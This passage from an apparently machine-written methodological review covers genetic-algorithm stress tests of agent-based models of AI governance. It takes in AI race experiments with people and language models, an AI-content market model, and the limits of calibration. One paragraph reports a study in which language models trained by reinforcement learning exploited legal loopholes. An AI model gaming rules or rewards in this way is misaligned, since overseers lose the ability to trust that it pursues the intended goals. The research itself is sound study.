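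A genetic algorithm with few replicates could barely detect such a difference. With 15 runs per setting, as in the Anasazi search, and a true rate of one in a thousand, 98.5% of settings would show no disaster and get the same score. A setting with one disaster would get an estimated rate of one in fifteen, about 67 times too high. Running each of 3,000 settings 3,000 times would reduce the problem but take 104 days at one second per run.

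The search needs a score that changes before a catastrophe occurs. The insurance simulation scores each incident from 0 to 1, based on how many tasks failed, how serious the failures were and how much they cost. An incident counts as "material" at 0.46, or at a lower score if the loss is large enough, so a setting where the worst score is 0.45 is closer to a material incident than one where it is 0.10.

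This score would still be a poor guide to bankruptcies. Its loss component stops rising once the loss reaches 0.15% of a firm's assets, so a loss of 0.2% adds as much to the score as one of 20%. A better measure is the lowest cash level any firm reaches. Firms start with cash worth 30% of their assets and fail when it drops below zero. A setting in which the weakest firm's cash falls to 2% of its assets is closer to producing a bankruptcy than one in which it falls to 15%, even if no firm fails in either.

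Near misses help only if they have the same causes as the disasters. A search for low cash might find settings where high premiums slowly drain the firms' cash, even though the analyst wanted to study AI failures. The analyst should check what drained the cash, then run the best candidate settings enough times to count actual bankruptcies.

Cumulative hazard is another graded measure. An agent-based model can add each month's hazard to a running total instead of drawing a random number to decide whether a catastrophe happens. Every replicate then gives a usable probability, even when the risk is one in a thousand. This works for a catastrophe that would end the run, but the simulation still has to let insured incidents happen, because each one affects what firms do afterwards.

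Running the insurance simulation more times cannot produce types of failure that are absent from the 68,058 office tasks it is based on. A type of failure that occurs in one task per million had only about a 7% chance of appearing among them.

### Predicting runs instead of running them

Each run of the insurance simulation involves about 44,000 decisions by a language model, so a search as large as the Anasazi stress test, with 45,000 runs, would need about two billion. A surrogate, which is a statistical model that takes little compute, could reduce the number of runs by predicting some of the scores. Arzamasov used this approach for scenario discovery.

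Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine Learning—Assisted Calibration of Agent-Based Models*, tested surrogates inside two search methods, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation. In particle swarm optimisation, a group of settings moves through the parameter space, each drawn towards both its own best point so far and the group's best. In each round, the search proposed 50 settings, the surrogate ranked them, and the simulator ran only the best 25. The surrogate then learned from the results. Over 50 rounds, this reduces the number of settings to simulate from 2,500 to 1,275.

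They used two economic models, one of traders in a financial market and one of growing firms. For each, they generated data with known parameter values and checked how closely the searches recovered those values. They tried five types of surrogate and four measures of fit, and repeated every combination five times.

| Model | Search | Time saved by surrogates | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
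| Financial market | Genetic algorithm | 36–39% | Worse with two of the five surrogates |
| Financial market | Particle swarm | 36–38% | No clear effect |
| Growing firms | Genetic algorithm | 34–49% | No clear effect |
| Growing firms | Particle swarm | No clear saving | No clear effect |

The best single combinations had errors 20% and 64% lower than the best searches without surrogates. But each was the best of 40 combinations, so luck probably helped. Habtemariam and Lee accept that the evidence supports the claim that surrogates save time, but not that they generally improve accuracy. Of the two search methods, a particle swarm produced the best result for the financial market and a genetic algorithm the best for the growing firms.

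With surrogates, the particle swarm simulated fewer settings of the growth model, but those settings had more firms, so each run took longer. A search of an AI market could lose the time that surrogates save in the same way if the number of developers is one of the parameters.

A surrogate can be useful even when its predictions are bad. The second-best combination for the financial market used a linear surrogate whose predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The search needed only a rough ranking of the settings, because the simulator supplied the actual scores.

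Ranking fails when the interesting settings look unpromising. Suppose that in the five-developer model, incidents generally become rarer as the audit rate rises from 0% to 50%, but jump at rates between 40% and 41%. Fifty random settings would miss that band about 36% of the time. Even if one landed in it, a straight line fitted to all fifty results would still slope downwards. A search for frequent incidents would then rank the high audit rates last and never simulate them, so it would miss the jump.

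Habtemariam and Lee point out that a surrogate averages over the random variation between runs, which gives the search a smoother surface. But with few runs near a boundary, a surrogate can't distinguish random variation from an abrupt change. Their experiments tested how well the searches recovered known parameters and didn't test whether they found a boundary between regimes.

They also describe earlier work by Edali and Yücel, who repeatedly ran simulations where their surrogate's predictions were least certain and found tipping points that random sampling had missed. An analyst can also set aside some runs for settings chosen at random, whatever the surrogate predicts for them. For the insurance simulation, it would also make sense to search the rule-based version first and rerun only the most worrying settings with the language model. The two versions already give different bankruptcy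 results at the default settings, so some failures would probably disappear in the rerun, and the search would miss any that occur only with the language model.

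## A genetic algorithm that chose the regime: a market for AI-generated content

AI-generated content can drive people out of a market without any accident or broken rule. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) simulated such a market and used a genetic algorithm to choose some of its parameters. The algorithm searched for a market in which some human creators survive alongside AI, rather than for conditions under which a policy fails. They then studied that market in detail.

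### Creators, AI models and consumers

The simulation runs for 200 periods with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. AI content costs 5% as much to produce as human content, but its quality cannot exceed 65% of the human maximum.

AI content also adds to information overload, which Zhang and Zhang call "information pollution". In their equations, a consumer who buys an item of quality q at price p gains:

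θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here θ is how much the consumer values quality, D is the amount of AI content on the market, and β and η set how heavily that content burdens consumers. The last term applies to every buyer, including those who buy only human work. Human creators can therefore lose customers because of overload even if their own quality and prices stay the same.

In each period, a creator can carry on, learn new skills, adopt AI or leave. Creators learn which choice to make by Q-learning, like the firms in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*. They leave when their savings run out or when they expect to do better elsewhere.

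Creators' incomes fall as soon as cheap AI content arrives. Between periods 40 and 60, the number of active human creators drops almost to zero. It then partly recovers and settles at nine, or 18% of the original number, and these creators hold 16.4% of the market. On average, they have lost technical skill and gained creative skill. Zhang and Zhang present the result as a challenge to the usual S-curve, in which a new technology spreads smoothly.

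### Three parameters and a score

The genetic algorithm varied three parameters. Zhang and Zhang call the chosen setting "Goldilocks V4.0".

| Parameter | Range searched | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for leaving the market | 0.0005 to 0.0020 | 0.0012 |
| Rate at which creators enter | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.05 |
| AI's creative learning rate | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.010 |

The fitness was:

F = α<sub>1</sub> × human survival rate − α<sub>2</sub> × |D − D<sub>target</sub>|

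The algorithm therefore favoured settings where many creators survived and the amount of AI content was close to a target. It required a survival rate above zero and penalised settings in which human creators died out before period 40. Zhang and Zhang describe V4.0 as the centre of a cluster of settings where survival stabilised at about 18%.

The paper does not give the weights α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> or the target, and different values could easily change which setting wins. Suppose one setting hits the target exactly and 18% of creators survive, while another misses the target by 0.3 and 60% survive. With both weights equal to 1, the scores are 0.18 and 0.30, so the second setting wins. If α<sub>2</sub> is 2 instead, the second setting scores zero and the first wins.

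### Matching data, finding a failure, or finding something interesting

The same algorithm could serve three purposes in this market, depending on what the analyst rewards.

| Purpose | What the score would reward |
|---|---|
| Matching data | Creators leaving at the rate seen in a real market |
| Finding a failure | A tax on AI content leaving fewer human creators than no tax would |
| Finding something interesting | Some creators surviving while others leave |

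Zhang and Zhang call their model calibrated, but they searched for an interesting market rather than a match with data. Some of their inputs have a factual rationale, such as the low cost of AI content, but the score rewards higher survival without comparing it with any observed rate. The search would count as calibration to its target for AI content if they had stated that target. They also chose the value of β, the sensitivity to overload, for the result it gives. They describe it as "calibrated to produce Inverted-U welfare", meaning that welfare first rises and then falls as AI content grows.

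### How much does the collapse show?

Zhang and Zhang searched to avoid trivial outcomes, which is a good reason. If every creator leaves at once, or nobody uses AI, there is no adaptation to study. Their score also did not reward a temporary collapse, because it measured survival and AI content, not the path the market took. The result therefore shows that the model can produce a collapse followed by a partial recovery.

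The search result is weak evidence of how common that pattern is. A market that ends with 18% of its creators must have lost most of them, so the search had already selected for heavy losses. Only the dip below 18% and the rebound could have been surprising.

A single setting from the selected region does not show whether the dip and rebound occur in 5% of the parameter space or in half of it. Similarly, the 75% failure rate in NIST's cloud search did not show how common failures were.

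The timing of the reported collapse is also suspicious, because it begins in period 40 and the penalty covered extinctions before period 40. A setting with an earlier collapse might have led to full extinction and been penalized. The match may be a coincidence, but Zhang and Zhang could check by repeating the search with the cut-off at period 20 and at period 60.

The search may also have contributed to the recovery. If the number of active creators fell almost to zero, nine of them cannot have stayed active throughout. Some probably entered or returned after the collapse, and the search set the entry rate. Zhang and Zhang attribute the recovery to survivors who moved into creative work. Rerunning the setting with no new entrants would show how much of the recovery comes from those survivors.

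The move into creative work results partly from the parameters the search selected. It selected a creative learning rate for AI only a ninth of the way up its range, which leaves creative work largely to humans.

Nine survivors is also a small number. If each of the 50 creators independently had an 18% chance of surviving, the total would usually vary between about 4 and 14 from run to run. Zhang and Zhang do not say how many replicates they ran.

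They recommend a tax on the volume of AI content. In support, they write that a moderate cost prevented the collapse in the V4.0 simulation, but their results for V4.0 show the collapse. They report no runs comparing the market with and without the tax. A stress test of their proposal would start with that comparison and then search for settings where the tax makes things worse.

### What to disclose about a search

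Poor reporting is common in better-established fields too. Dankwa, Cavalli and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of transmission-dynamic infectious disease models*, drew up a 16-item checklist for reporting how modellers calibrated a disease model. They scored 419 models of tuberculosis, HIV and malaria on 15 of the items, and found all 15 reported for only 18 models (4%). Code was available for one model in five. *Validation of population-based disease simulation models* describes an earlier checklist for cancer models, which also covers the criteria for an acceptable fit and for stopping the search.

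Those checklists are for models fitted to data. When a search selects an interesting regime, readers also need to know what it passed over.

| What to report | What Zhang and Zhang report |
|---|---|
| Fitness | The formula, without its weights or target |
| Ranges | All three |
| Rejected regions | The rules for rejection, but not how many settings broke them or where |
| Number and size of searches | Nothing on the number of searches, settings per generation, generations or replicates |
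| Results from an even sample | None for the three searched parameters |

The number of searches matters because an analyst who runs ten searches with different weights and writes up the most striking one has selected twice, once within each search and once among the ten. The name V4.0 suggests earlier versions, but Zhang and Zhang do not describe them. One of their charts is headed "Validation: 4/6 Passed", but they do not explain the six tests or the two that failed.

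Readers also need the exact settings to reproduce a result. For V4.0, the main text gives AI learning rates of 0.12 for technical skill and 0.025 for creative skill, while the appendix gives 0.10 and 0.010. Technical learning is about five times as fast as creative learning with the main text's rates and ten times as fast with the appendix's.

An even sample of the parameter space would be the most useful addition. With only three parameters, ten values of each make 1,000 settings, or 20,000 runs at 20 replicates per setting. For each run, Zhang and Zhang could record how many creators remain at the end and whether their number had earlier dropped below half that level. They could then report how often a temporary collapse occurs across the whole space and among settings with partial survival.

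They already do something like this for β by plotting welfare at several values of it. In these plots, welfare rises steadily with AI content when β is 0.5 but falls sharply when β is 2.5 or more, so the inverted U depends on β.

### Has anyone run a stress test like this?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used a genetic algorithm to stress-test an agent-based model of AI governance. Zhang and Zhang used the algorithm for a different purpose, and modellers have used simpler methods to test how sensitive their results are. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* varied one mechanism at a time, and *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* used a Latin hypercube. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) used a dense grid to solve 49,686 versions of a two-player game about AI development, and mapped where regulation backfires. Paz's policy laboratory would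 look for conditions under which a policy increases the harm it targets, but it is still a proposal.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* has already used a genetic algorithm to search combinations of measures against harms from AI in the media. For political manipulation alone, 31 measures give more than two billion combinations. A language model rewrote short stories about each harm as if the chosen measures were in force, then rated how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. The fitness score combined this improvement with the measures' cost and public support.

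The researchers tried seven sets of weights and published their code and the algorithm's settings, so readers can see how far the recommendations depend on the weights. With equal weights, the algorithm usually chose one or two measures. When only harm reduction counted, it chose eleven on average, often including some that experts had ruled out as unworkable. But the stories contain no interacting developers or regulators, and the algorithm searched for good policies rather than failures.

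Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2025) use a closer method in *HEAS*. They used a genetic algorithm to choose tax, audit, subsidy and penalty rates in a simulation of business regulation, with 300 policies per generation, 150 generations and five runs per policy. They were also searching for good policies, and their simulation is not about AI. In a separate predator-prey model, they tested the winning policies on 64 scenarios that the search had not used, a check that would also suit AI governance.

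Other researchers have stress-tested rules without a genetic algorithm. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning in 32 environments based on real rules. The models rediscovered loopholes that had taken formal action or amendments to close. *LegalSim* (2025) simulates litigation in which agents learn to exploit court procedure.

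*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an evolutionary stress test. It pitted two teams of language-model agents against each other in simple games, with each team following a written set of rules. In one experiment, the first team kept a fixed set of cooperative rules. These came from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026), where they had been evolved to make a small simulated society productive and peaceful. The second team's rules evolved against those fixed rules, with a language model proposing the mutations.

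At first, each team's score did not depend on how the other team did. The second team became productive instead of hostile, and the two teams' scores were almost unrelated. Kumar and colleagues then scored the second team by its lead over the first. The second team still never got ahead in 30 generations, but the researchers do not conclude that the cooperative rules are robust in general.

Another experiment rewarded the second team, the attackers, only for the damage it did, on a scale where 1 means total defeat for the cooperators. When each score was based on two runs, the attackers reached 0.87 by generation 5 but fell back to 0.51 by generation 30. With five runs per score, they stayed effective and finished at 0.83. Each of these figures comes from a single search, so some of the difference could be luck.

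A hand-written 20-line program did better than either search. It walked up to the nearest opponent and attacked, eliminating every cooperator by turn 8 for a perfect score of 1. The program seems to have had access to which agents were opponents, while the evolved team had to infer this. Even so, an evolutionary search that fails to break a set of rules may have missed a very simple attack.

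## Do the simulated agents behave like anyone?

The agents in these models follow rules that the modellers mostly chose. Developers in the race models copy whoever earns more, firms in the rule-gaming model learn by trial and error, and language models make the decisions in the insurance market. If real developers decide differently, a search may find failures that would never happen to them and miss some that would. Researchers have begun to check the rules for AI races by having people and language models play the race.

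### People in a race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe development, to move one step forward, or unsafe development, to move 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more straight away. If both chose safe development, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose unsafe development, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

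Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. At the 60% maximum, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

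Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people, with an average age of 28.5. About 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

### What the researchers predicted, and what they noticed later

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play unsafe less often at the 90% level than at the 60% level. They also expected a person's taste for risk to predict unsafe play. They measured this taste before the race by having each person choose among six gambles.

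The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people played unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, although the difference in risk should have mattered a lot. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe earn 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe can expect about 27 each at the 60% level and 7 at the 90% level.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% level to their original plan after seeing that people did not behave as their model predicted, because an updated model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. People did play unsafe more often at that level, 64% of the time. But the 10% group took part later, and 69% of it was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference between the 10% level and the others was not statistically significant.

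The experiment's other findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. The clearest is that people responded to their opponent's last move. Among people who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

That figure depends on the statistical model. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent response may therefore come from differences between reckless and careful pairs, although copying could itself have caused those differences.

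The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of playing unsafe by about 26%. This effect was barely significant, and only with an adjustment for the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate was that leaders were more likely to play unsafe again. Unsafe moves also create leads, so people who often play unsafe tend to be ahead.

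*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) reran the main regression on the public data and got almost identical coefficients. This confirms the calculation, but testing the pattern would require new players and a preregistered hypothesis.

### The strategy that earlier models left out

Only one of the three strategies in the original race model responded to the rival, and it started safe. Han and colleagues wrote that they left out other strategies for simplicity. But many people in the experiment started unsafe and then responded to their rival. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added a fourth strategy, which plays unsafe in the first round and copies the rival from then on.

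This strategy is effective against a rival that is always safe. Its single unsafe move gives it a half-step lead that the rival never closes. In a nine-round race at the 90% level, it wins the prize and earns 10.4 units from the rounds. Its chance of a setback is only 10% because it was unsafe in one round out of nine. Its expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. But two players using this strategy copy each other's unsafe opening for the whole race and expect only 7 units each.

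No search over the original model's parameters could have found the missing strategy, because the list of strategies is part of the model's structure. The model's random changes of strategy couldn't have found it either, since a developer can switch only to another strategy on the list. The researchers noticed it was missing by watching people play.

The omission could also matter for the regimes of the original model. In its 100-round race, one unsafe opening round would carry only a hundredth of the full risk. If a half-step lead were enough to win the prize, the new strategy would beat developers that are always safe, even at the high disaster probabilities where the formulas predict safety.

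In the revised model, the strategy that starts safe and then copies does best at the 90% level. Against an unsafe rival it stays half a step behind, so it loses the race and avoids any setback. It earns 16.6 units over nine rounds, while a player who was unsafe from the start would expect 7. This advantage comes from the rule that only winners suffer setbacks. In the original model, an unsafe developer could suffer a disaster whether or not it won. A real company that skipped safety work could still have an accident if it finished second.

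### A good fit needs a lot of noise

The revised model uses the same imitation formula as Ray's model of science funding, where β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. Figures from Pham and colleagues show that the model predicts extreme behaviour with strong selection (β = 2) and a 2% chance of a random change of strategy. The figures for people cover the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe play by people | Unsafe play in the model |
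|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 56% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 56% | 1.9% |

A genetic algorithm searching this version for a change of regime would easily find the sharp drop between 60% and 90%, but people showed no drop between those levels.

The model fits people best with β = 0.01 and a 5% chance of a random change. When a player compares their strategy with one that earns 10 units more, the probability of copying it is 52.5% at β = 0.01, whereas at β = 2 they are practically certain to copy it. With the best-fitting settings, the model reproduces the general pattern, with the most unsafe play at the 10% level and little difference between the other two.

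That is a weak test of the model. Fernández Domingos and Han could adjust two numbers to match three medians, and the medians came from the same experiment that had suggested the fourth strategy. Noise alone also gets fairly close to how people played, which was unsafe 56% to 64% of the time. If all four strategies were equally common, exactly half of all moves would be unsafe at any level of risk, because each strategy has a mirror image with safe and unsafe swapped.

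An analyst searching such a model should vary β and the rate of random changes along with the other parameters. If a boundary exists only when players reliably copy success, the analyst needs a reason to think that AI companies do so. They might be more consistent than people playing online for £2, since they have advisers and far more at stake, but the experiment can't show how consistent companies are.

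### Seven language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported how seven language models played this race against copies of themselves. They compared 60 records of play per model with the records of 340 people. The table shows the share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds and which information best predicted a player's later moves. It leaves out Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, whose share of unsafe moves was between those of the other two Gemini models.

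| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Lead or deficit in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stood out |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

A model can come close to the human average without playing like people. GPT-5.4-nano was two points below the human average, but its moves followed no clear rule, while people's moves depended most on what their opponent had just done. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its opponent much as people did, but played unsafe less than half as often. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on nearly every move at the 10% level and on almost none at the 90% level.

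Pham and colleagues also sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three, and nearly all of the two Claude models' records fell into two. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since 340 different people should vary more than one model given the same prompt repeatedly. But the gap matters for simulations in which a single model makes every company's decisions. The simulated market may have much less variety than a real one, so a search could miss failures that occur only when a reckless company meets a careful one.

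Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies. The payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of companies.

The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An analyst can therefore get almost any amount of safety from some of these models by changing one sentence, which makes that sentence a parameter of the simulation even if the analyst doesn't list it as one. Among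 people, measured taste for risk had almost no relationship with unsafe play.

### Checking that a model follows the game

A language model can produce moves that look sensible while misreading the state of the race. Pham and colleagues checked for this by putting 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model not among the seven in the table above.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
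| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could recall the rules but could not apply them reliably as the race went on. Giving it the result of the relevant calculation raised overall accuracy from 52% to 76%. Stronger models would probably do better, and these scores don't show that the other seven models fail in the same way. But Pham and colleagues did not give those seven the same test. GPT-5-nano may have played safe in response to the risk, or because it lost track of the score.

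Pham and colleagues also told Qwen2.5-7B eight different stories about the race without changing the rules or payoffs, and its unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33% depending on the story. They then replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different play from a version without a story when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. This comparison is hard to interpret because the meaning of the letters alternated between repetitions, and the model correctly answered only 12.5% of the related questions about updating the state.

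In a separate set of 60 races, half of the prompts included a card with the payoff, progress and risk for each possible outcome of the current round. The rate of unsafe play was 60.8% with the card and 52.0% without it, although the margins of error overlap. Only 3.3% of first-round moves differed. Most of the difference arose in later rounds, as each changed move altered the situation in the next round.

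Modellers who use language models as agents can run the same checks before a search. They can ask each model to report the current state and compare its answer with the simulator's records. After the search, they can rename the actions, reorder the options and rerun the worst settings it found. In a simulation with explicit rules, renaming an action throughout the code doesn't change the results. If a failure disappears when a "fine" is renamed a "charge", it depended on the wording of the prompt, which rerunning the simulation with new random numbers would not reveal.

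### A war game in which each model plays its maker

In *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation*, a war game published by DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L in May 2026, Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. The design is loosely based on *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises.

Each turn represents a year. The four companies can exchange short messages, and each picks up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or reducing a competitor's influence. A panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini checks the companies' reasoning and proposed actions before the actions take effect. Afterwards, another panel of the same three models scores how well aligned each company's behaviour was. A company's overall score combines this rating with its computing power, capital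 and influence.

The weights in that score strongly affected how the models played. The models bought computing power and invested when resources had more weight, but held back in the race for computing power and sent more honest messages when alignment had more weight. The game can therefore show how these models respond to a scoring rule, but using it to predict real companies would require knowing what those companies are trying to maximise.

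The designers' other observations come from a few dozen runs of only three turns, and they call their analysis preliminary. Claude improved its position the most relative to its starting point. The judges are also Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with none from DeepSeek, so the comparison between companies may not be fair. DeepSeek became more transparent and democratic than its assigned values suggested, and the designers could not explain why.

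None of the seven actions involves doing or skipping safety work, so the game leaves out the central choice in the race models. The game also gives no reason to think that a model decides as its maker would. Anthropic trained Claude to be a useful assistant, not to predict how Anthropic's board would vote. The designers could test this by swapping the roles. If Claude runs DeepSeek much as it runs Anthropic, the results describe Claude's behaviour rather than the companies'.

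### Standing in for boards and states

The people in the race experiment were poor substitutes for a company's board. They decided alone, had two minutes per move and stood to lose only a few pounds. They could not talk to their rival, and a setback hurt nobody else. A board can take weeks over a decision and has to consider investors, lawyers and regulators. Figures such as the 56% rate of unsafe play should therefore not go into a model of real companies.

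The tendency to respond to a rival may carry over better, because it also appears in many experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate. But those experiments mostly involve ordinary people too. Kertzer compared 162 experimental effects on ordinary citizens with the same effects on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups differed significantly in only 19 of them.

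This is less reassuring than it seems, because *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found that few of the experiments clearly affected either citizens or elites. Only 28 effects were significant among citizens and 30 among elites. An experiment that affects neither group can't show that they respond alike. Among the 30 effects that were significant for elites, the groups differed in 19. That share is probably too high, since picking significant effects favours cases where chance exaggerated the elites' response. Whether elites and citizens respond alike is still unclear, and even a clear answer would apply only to individual officials, not to boards or governments that decide as a group.

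The evidence for language models as substitutes is worse. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of graduate students in simulated crises. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' between 17% and 33% of the time. The models' choices matched 25% to 54% of the time in the first round but only 16% to 33% in the second, which is about as often as chance. The drop may look larger than it was because the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had only one round.

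Comparisons with experts also found differences. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put experts and language models through the same simulated crisis between the US and China over Taiwan. According to *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), the models differed from the experts in their strategic tendencies and in how much aggression they treated as appropriate. These results concern older models, but a recent study of models playing international relations games, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), does not claim that their behaviour mirrors that of human decision-makers or states. The safest use of a language model in a simulation is to represent itself, for example when simulating a company that lets an AI agent choose its suppliers.

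Companies' own policies are more direct evidence of their rules. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that clause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

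These policies support the idea that developers respond to their rivals, but not the rule that they copy a rival's last move. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival releases a system. The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. A modeller could write a rule in which a developer partly relaxes its safeguards some months after a rival's release, and use the dates of real policy changes to estimate the delay. That estimate would rest on only a few changes, and companies may not have given their real reasons for them.

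## What a search cannot establish about the real world

Doubts about how companies make decisions are part of a larger problem with stress tests:

1. A search tries only settings within the ranges and the structure that the analyst chose.
2. Nobody knows whether any of those settings describes the real AI industry.
3. Therefore, finding no failure does not show that a policy is safe, and finding a failure does not show that it is dangerous.

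The first premise is true of every search over parameters. If anything, it overstates what a search covers, because a search visits only a tiny part of the space it is allowed to explore. Analysts can make the premise less restrictive by searching over rules as well as numbers.

The second premise is a matter of degree, and a modeller of AI companies has far less to check a simulation against than NIST had for its cloud simulator. But not knowing whether a setting is realistic doesn't show that it is unrealistic.

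A search cannot prove anything about the real world, but it can provide evidence. When it finds a failure, people can inspect the specific setting that produced it and judge whether that setting is plausible. A search that finds nothing is harder to judge, because its value depends on everything the analyst left out.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that testing a model against the past cannot establish that it is true, even if it fits. They use "verification" to mean establishing truth, which is much stronger than checking that code does what its author intended.

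Their argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a proof in formal logic, the premises include everything relevant. Natural systems are open. A sincere promise to stay home if it rains can leave out a circumstance that turns out to matter, such as a death in the family. Groundwater models leave things out too, and modellers have to guess many of the inputs.

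When a model's output doesn't match the data, something is wrong, but the mismatch often doesn't show what. A match is also hard to interpret, because several models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel out. Suppose 20% of real AI developers skip safety work each month, and each one that does has a 10% chance of an incident. A model in which 40% skip it, each with a 5% chance of an incident, would produce the right number of incidents. But if a policy persuaded 20% of all developers to stop skipping safety work, it would prevent every incident in reality and only half in the model.

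Modellers sometimes fit a model to part of their data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fails this test and the modellers adjust it again, which turns the test into more calibration. They also cite a review of five studies that compared hydrological models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because it had changed unexpectedly.

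This argument doesn't justify ignoring models, since engineers rely on simulated wind tunnels that nobody can prove true in this strict sense either. Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions support a model, especially when they are many and varied. Engineers can test many predictions by running experiments, but someone modelling the effect of an AI law may get only one chance to compare a prediction with the outcome, after the law is in force.

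### Two settings with the same past

The problem is most serious when models that fit the past equally well predict different effects for a policy. A simplified version of the five-developer model shows how this can happen. Each month, the regulator has a 25% chance of auditing each developer, and an audit always detects skipped safety work. A developer that skips safety work has a 5% chance of an incident that month, while a developer that does the work has no risk of one.

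In the "deterrence" setting, developers' chance of skipping falls as the audit rate rises. It is 50% minus 0.4 times the audit rate, or 40% at the current rate.

In the "catch-up" setting, developers ignore the audit rate, but a fine sets them back. A developer skips with a probability of one third in a normal month and always skips in the month after a fine. If s is the share that skip and a is the audit rate, then as is the share fined, and in the long run:

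s = as + (1 − as)/3

At an audit rate of 25%, s is again 40%, so the two settings produce the same average numbers of fines and incidents. The regulator then doubles the audit rate to 50%.

| | Before, in both settings | After, with deterrence | After, with catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers skipping each month | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Fines per year | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Incidents per year | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

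Doubling the audits cuts incidents by a quarter in one setting and raises them by a quarter in the other. A genetic algorithm that calibrated the model to the totals would score both settings equally and return one of them at random. An analyst who then tested the policy only on that setting could recommend or reject it with equal confidence, depending on which setting the algorithm had returned.

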